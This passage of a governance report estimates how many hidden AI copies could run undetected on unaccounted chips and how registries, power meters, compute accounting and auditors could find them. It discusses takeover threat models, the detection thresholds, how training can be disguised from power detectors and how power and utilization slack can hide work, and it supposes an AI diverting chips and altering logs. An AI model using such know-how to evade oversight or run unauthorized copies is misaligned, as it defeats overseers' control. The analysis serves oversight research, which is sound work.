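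### How much the number can vary

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces the Chinese developer DeepSeek's statistics for its whole service on one day in February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak arithmetic. They generated 168 billion tokens, or 1.9 million a second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so DeepSeek was running about 93,000 copies at a time, or 51 per H100e. The texts were short, averaging about 5,000 tokens.

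Other operators may process far fewer tokens than DeepSeek on similar chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 116 tokens a second per chip, including input, when each user receives 30 tokens a second. DeepSeek's chips each handled almost 5,000, also including input. DeepSeek served its users more slowly, spread the model across many servers, and avoided reprocessing more than half of its input by storing earlier results. A hidden deployment without that expertise might run far fewer copies than the table shows.

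Faster copies also need much more hardware. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each user received tokens about ten times as fast while total output fell about 30-fold, so the chip could serve only about one three-hundredth as many users.

Larger models also reduce the number of copies. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters per token. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a guess of 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5. If arithmetic were the only limit, an H100e that could run 20 copies of Kimi K2.6 could run roughly 2 to 13 copies of GPT-5.

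Better software can raise the number of copies without new chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that the output of B200 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro rose about 1.7-fold in the six weeks after the model's release. An estimate of copies per chip can therefore be out of date within weeks.

### Which populations would be flagged?

The next table converts the detection thresholds for each kind of record into numbers of AI copies, assuming 20 copies per H100e. Older chips or a larger model could cut these numbers by a factor of ten.

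| Record | Threshold, end of 2025 (H100e) | Copies | Threshold, late 2026 (H100e) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and owners | 5 million | 100 million | 10.5 million | 210 million |
| Data centers with a known location | 8 million | 160 million | 20 million | 400 million |
| Use by five leading developers, if all other use is known | 2.3 million | 46 million | 5.7 million | 114 million |
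| H100 rents, to match an ordinary monthly swing | 1.8 million | 36 million | 4.4 million | 88 million |

The threshold for rents depends on an assumed link between supply and price, so it is the least certain of the four.

Twenty million agents running on 1 million H100e would have been below all of these thresholds, even at the end of 2025. A test based on chip sales, with a standard error of 1.5 million H100e, would have flagged them about 16% of the time. It would have flagged 2 million agents running on 100,000 H100e less than 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were hidden.

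Evidence about individual sites can reveal much smaller populations. A new building with 10,000 H100e could run 200,000 copies, and analysts could probably recognise it in satellite images if nobody had disguised it. A utility that looked for constant loads could find a separately metered cluster of 16 H100s, which might run between about 20 and 300 copies. But neither method would find copies on rented or diverted chips inside a known data center. Only the last two rows of the table apply to those copies, and computing that a customer pays for may not appear as unexplained use in either row.

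The number of copies that could go unnoticed is growing faster than the detection thresholds. If errors stay the same percentage of the total, the thresholds rise with the world's stock of AI computing, by about 2.6-fold a year. Each H100e can also run more agents each year as software, memory and connections between chips improve.

### How many copies would a takeover attempt need?

Nobody knows how many AI copies could run below the detection threshold. Most people who have estimated numbers of AI copies were asking about research or the economy, but their estimates still show why some people would worry about thousands of copies and others only about millions.

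*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the computing behind AI 2027, a scenario with two endings, one of which has AI systems taking over. It projects that the leading company will run 300,000 AI copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of that year to automate its research. The copies are better than people at coding at the start of the year, and far better at research too by the end. They work at 230 to 430 tokens a second and use 400,000 H100e, rising to 1 million, which is 6% of the company's computing. A hidden deployment of that size would be below all the late-2026 thresholds for world totals.

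Far fewer copies might be enough if each were as good as a leading specialist. Epoch AI estimates that the companies developing the most advanced AI have around 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. Ten thousand copies with the same skills could match that workforce, and they could work around the clock and share what they learned. At 20 copies per H100e, they would need 500 H100e.

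Arguments that it would take millions of AI copies to have a large effect usually start from the size of the human workforce. *Counting AGIs* argues that the world would at first be "virtually unchanged" if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, were so expensive to run that only a few copies could exist. A hundred million copies as productive as typical American workers would be like doubling the US workforce. Epoch AI likewise thinks that 7 million AI workers would be too few to drive explosive economic growth, because the world's working population is about a hundred times larger.

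These comparisons matter for a takeover if the AI would have to replace much of the labour that keeps factories, power plants and armies running. If it could instead succeed by breaking into computer systems, designing weapons or persuading people to do the physical work, the comparisons matter much less, and the quality of the copies could matter more than their number.

### How much computing is one capable copy?

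People also disagree about how much hardware a capable copy needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's roughly 480,000 H100e for inference could do the work of 7 million people on tasks its models could already perform. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 workers, or nearly 5 H100e each.

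Epoch AI's higher figure combines two ways of measuring a day's work. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. A copy running all day at 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens. That equals the work of about 13 people based on human thinking speed, or 0.4 to 4 people based on GPT-5's token use.

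01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 6.8 million digital employees worldwide. If they shared the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, each would have more than two H100e. But the blog also estimates that these digital employees could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. Their advantage would be smaller when operating ordinary desktop software, where AI agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people do.

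Copies that try to improve themselves would also need hardware for experiments. Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its computing for research experiments by the end of 2027, and 6% to run the AI researchers. Including the experiments would raise the hardware needed from about 1 million to 6 million H100e. That would exceed some of the late-2026 thresholds, although the thresholds will probably have risen by the time such a deployment could exist.

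The table shows how much hardware different populations would need.

| Copies needed | At 20 copies per H100e | At 1.4 copies per H100e | At 5 H100e per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 H100e | 7,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e |
| 1 million | 50,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e | 5 million H100e |
| 100 million | 5 million H100e | 71 million H100e | 500 million H100e |

Outside accounting would be quite useful against a takeover attempt that needed 100 million copies. At 20 copies per H100e, the attempt would have required 5 million H100e of hidden hardware. If all of it was at unlisted sites at the end of 2025, a chip count could have detected it about 95% of the time. At either of the lower rates, the attempt would need more chips than the world has so far.

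A million copies that each needed 5 H100e, or 5 million in total, would also have been detectable at the end of 2025. By late 2026, if errors had grown in proportion to sales, the chance of flagging them would have fallen to about 47%. If the million copies needed only 50,000 H100e in total, their computing would have been far too small to detect in any world total at either date.

If ten thousand copies were enough, counting the world's chips would give almost no protection. Even at 5 H100e each, they would need only 50,000 H100e, and the standard error of the chip count at the end of 2025 was 30 times larger. Outsiders might still find the copies if they all ran in one new building, but finding them in an ordinary data center would depend on the operator's own records.

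## Which additional records would lower the threshold?

Many errors in outside accounting arise because analysts have to estimate things that somebody already knows. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, cloud companies know who rents their chips, and operators know which jobs they run. Researchers have proposed several ways to share or check this information.

| Record | Error it would reduce | Cases it could help with |
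|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | chips sold, unlisted owners, smuggling, installation delay | (a) unlisted site |
| Operators' declarations of research and inference | computing used by each company | (b) ordinary-looking customer; (c) diverted capacity, if someone checks them |
| Power meters compared with declared work | how much work known chips are doing | (c) |
| Customer identity checks | use by customers whom analysts cannot name | (b) |
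| Outside auditors with access to logs | who used each chip, and for what | (b) and (c) |

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers partly because secret sites can be small. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 existing data centers have capacities above 10 megawatts. Inspectors who focused on buildings would also waste time on data centers with no AI chips, and governments might refuse to let them into sensitive ones. The chip supply chain, by contrast, depends on fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction, and they think this might be enough for domestic regulation, where violators are likely to be less capable than a foreign state.

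The concern about small clusters arises because one model could be trained across many sites. It applies at least as strongly to inference, because copies of the model on separate servers can already work independently.

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers such a registry feasible in the near term and compares it to nuclear material accounting. To cover chips already sold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners of all but the smallest clusters to declare their chips. Officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, then visit suspicious sites.

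At the end of 2025, the test for unlisted hardware had a standard error of about 1.5 million H100e, mostly from the estimate of chips sold. An exact sales count would leave only the uncertainty about small owners and smuggled chips, lowering the detection threshold from 5 million H100e to about 2.1 million. If the registry also cut those two errors by three-quarters, the threshold would fall to about 500,000 H100e.

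A registry that covered only new chips would leave out those already operating. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that someone could add older, unregistered hardware to newer, tracked chips. If such a registry started now and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the 40 million H100e already operating would fall to 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. But the unregistered stock would still be 40 million H100e unless owners retired some of it.

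A registry also needs a way to confirm that chips are where their owners say they are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

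The check works only on installed, connected chips, so it cannot locate chips in a warehouse. But a chip's first reply would show roughly when it started operating, which could remove much of the uncertainty about installation delays. The check can also fail if someone extracts a chip's key or takes control of one of the servers.

In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The checks would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

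Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips imported by the Singapore company Megaspeed really were missing, requests for seven chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one that the company could not produce. If only 1% were missing, a 96% chance would require about 300 requests.

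Visits can fail too. A 2026 US indictment alleges that men linked to the server maker Super Micro put fake serial-number stickers on non-working replicas that stood in for servers they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

Governments could make chips easier to track by reducing the number of owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them to cloud services. That would reduce the error from small lawful owners, but many of them would become cloud customers. A hidden user among them would move from case (a) to case (b), where a chip registry helps little.

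### How many random visits would it take?

Inspectors could also look for unlisted hardware by visiting sites at random, as in Parshall's example of 131 hidden clusters. If inspectors visit a fraction f of the candidate sites, each cluster escapes with probability 1 − f, and all of them escape with probability (1 − f)^131. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability must be 5%, so f is about 2.3%. The general formula is:

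**visits = candidate sites × [1 − (1 − desired chance of a find)^(1 ÷ hidden sites)] ÷ chance that a visit to a hidden site succeeds**

A two-year search among 235,000 sites would need about 2,650 visits a year if there are 131 hidden clusters and about 24,000 if there are 13, assuming inspectors recognise every hidden cluster they visit. If they recognise only half, both numbers double.

Parshall chose these cluster counts because a covert training run of a given size needs a certain amount of computing within two years, but hidden inference has no such minimum. At 20 copies per H100e, 13 clusters of 16 H100s could run about 4,000 copies, and a single cluster could run about 320. If there were only one cluster, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 112,000 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

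Better records would shorten the list of sites to inspect. If registry and electricity data ruled out nine-tenths of the candidate sites, inspectors would need only a tenth as many visits.

### Declarations and compute accounting

Finding every unlisted site would still leave the much larger amount of computing at known sites to account for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even people with a small secret data center may prefer to run their largest jobs on monitored clusters, because most of the computing is there.

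AI developers could declare how many chips they use for research and how many for inference, but this alone would lower the threshold only slightly. At the end of 2025, the threshold for detecting unexplained use worldwide was about 6.7 million H100e. Exact figures from the five leading developers would have lowered it to 6.3 million, because the biggest errors came from everyone else's use and from installation delays. If cloud companies' declarations had also cut those two errors by three-quarters, the threshold would have fallen to about 1.6 million.

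A dishonest operator could simply declare a hidden deployment as research. In the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose, a verifier therefore checks whether the declared work is large enough to explain how long the chips were busy. One version of the calculation is:

**unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)**

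Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, so the result depends heavily on the utilization the verifier assumes.

For example, 10,000 chips active for 25 days provide 6 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared work would take all 6 million at 40% utilization, but only 4 million at 60%. If the verifier assumes 60% and an honest operator achieves only 40%, a third of the chip-hours will look unexplained. Assuming 40% instead would let a dishonest operator who achieves 60% hide 2 million chip-hours.

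Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilization and, if necessary, help honest operators reach it. The verifier would also rerun parts of the declared jobs on a separate, secure cluster to check that they could have produced the claimed results. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" to build computing infrastructure that rival countries would both trust.

Inference makes the calculation harder, because utilization changes with the length of the inputs and the number of requests the chips are handling together.

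### What a power meter can and cannot distinguish

Power meters are attractive because a verifier could install them outside the chips and would not have to trust the operator's software. They can help distinguish training from inference. During training, chips alternate between heavy computation and exchanging results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

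*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that can follow this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary electricity meter records.

The researchers also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector caught 87% of those runs within a day. In small experiments, training a model to the same standard with this disguise took 93% more computing.

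None of this distinguishes authorized inference from unauthorized inference. The detector treats inference as normal and raises an alarm when it finds the regular power pattern of training. Inference usually has no regular pattern, because servers add and remove requests at every step. A thousand hidden copies would produce the same kind of irregular power draw as serving a thousand paying customers, because what makes the copies unauthorized is who started them and why, and neither affects the electricity they use.

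A meter could still help check a declaration. If an operator said a cluster was training a model but the rhythm of training never appeared, the chips might be running hidden inference. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this, and the evidence would be ambiguous because research includes a lot of lawful inference, for instance when a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. Some lawful inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also have a rhythm like training. The simulation's model of inference has not been compared with real measurements.

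A meter might instead reveal that a data center is doing more work than it declared. The same researchers examine this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and find that power is a weak guide to the amount of computing. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. An operator who does the declared work more efficiently than the verifier expects can spend the saved energy on hidden work:

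**most hidden work = [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

Even when the verifier knows the number format of the declared work, that work can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, while a hidden operation may need only 0.51. If the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, this range allows hidden work equal to about 90% of capacity in the first part of the formula. Idle energy adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.

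A real operator might not reach this worst case, although the researchers found a schedule that could hide at least 41%. With the most restrictions on the operator, including reruns of the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. For an operator with 1 million H100e, that is still 59,000 H100e, enough to run about 1.2 million AI copies at 20 per H100e.

The measurements were made on a single chip, under the assumption that the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. If an AI system were instead diverting chips without the operator's knowledge, an operator with trustworthy logs could probably set a tighter limit on unexplained computing.

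### Checking customers

Under US export rules, chip sellers are already expected to follow up on warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs. Avellar and Grunewald propose stronger checks, in which sellers would search corporate filings for concealed owners. They rate these checks as moderately effective, but the checks happen before a sale and do not cover what the buyer does later. Checks on chip buyers would help with case (a). To help with case (b), cloud companies would have to run the same checks on customers who rent chips, which US export rules do not yet require.

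Avellar and Grunewald also propose that auditors examine how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer. These records could greatly help auditors trace the 6 to 10 million H100e that analysts could not assign to a leading developer at the end of 2025. A small, unknown company that rented 100,000 H100e might go unnoticed in a cloud company's revenue but stand out in its customer list. An auditor would need lists from several cloud companies to spot a customer that had split its computing among them.

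Knowing a customer's true identity does not reveal what it is computing. A real company with a plausible business could run a hidden deployment, or its own AI agents could start one without its knowledge. Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business takes little effort, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low.

### Auditors and internal logs

An auditor with access to job logs could find much smaller deployments than any test of world totals could. Suppose 0.1% of an operator's chip-hours go to hidden work. If the auditor examined 3,000 randomly chosen chip-hours, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip-hour (1 − 0.999^3,000). For an operator with 1 million H100e, the hidden work would occupy 1,000 H100e, enough to run about 20,000 copies.

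This calculation assumes that the logs are complete and that the auditor can recognise unauthorized work. An AI system or employee that can divert chips might also be able to alter the logs, so the auditor should compare them with an independent count of active chips. Growth also affects this calculation, though much less. If the operator's fleet grew 2.6-fold while the hidden deployment stayed the same size, the auditor would have to examine about 7,800 chip-hours.

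Scher and Thiergart suggest making inference easier to monitor by keeping a model's weights in a few closely watched data centers with very strong security. If this worked, hidden copies of the model could run only inside those data centers. It would not work for models whose weights are already public.

Some outsiders now have access to leading AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

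More auditors are due under an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

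It is unclear whether any of these arrangements covers compute records. METR's staff might be able to see Anthropic's job logs, but evaluating a model's behavior doesn't require checking what every chip was doing. The accord also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute. Unless they make their own arrangements, no outside auditor will examine their records of who rents their chips.

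### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Checking all these records would take money and staff. The US agency that enforces chip export rules has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They suggest that accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who checks the auditors under the White House accord, and the same question applies here. It is a fair question, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and so could gain from stricter requirements.

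Privacy is a bigger concern when monitoring extends to small users. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe privacy rights, and that monitoring military data centers could create security risks. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to uses involving thousands of chips. That limit would exempt most companies and nearly all individuals, but also a hidden deployment of 10,000 AI copies, which might need only 500 H100e. Whether the limit is acceptable depends on how many copies it would take to do serious harm.

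Companies also have good reasons to keep their logs private. Logs can reveal what a company is researching, who its customers are and how efficiently it runs its models. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine records on site under the company's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, or analyse sensitive data on a secure computer that reports only whether the company complied. The company could inspect a random sample of the monitoring devices to check that they did not collect anything else. Much of this technology still needs to be developed and tested.

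Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Publishing totals would be less intrusive than opening the logs. A company could report each quarter how many chips it was running and how it divided them among customers, research and its own products. Competitors would learn roughly how much it was investing in research, but not what the research was about. The totals would reduce some of the largest errors in outside accounting, although someone with access to the logs would still have to verify the totals.
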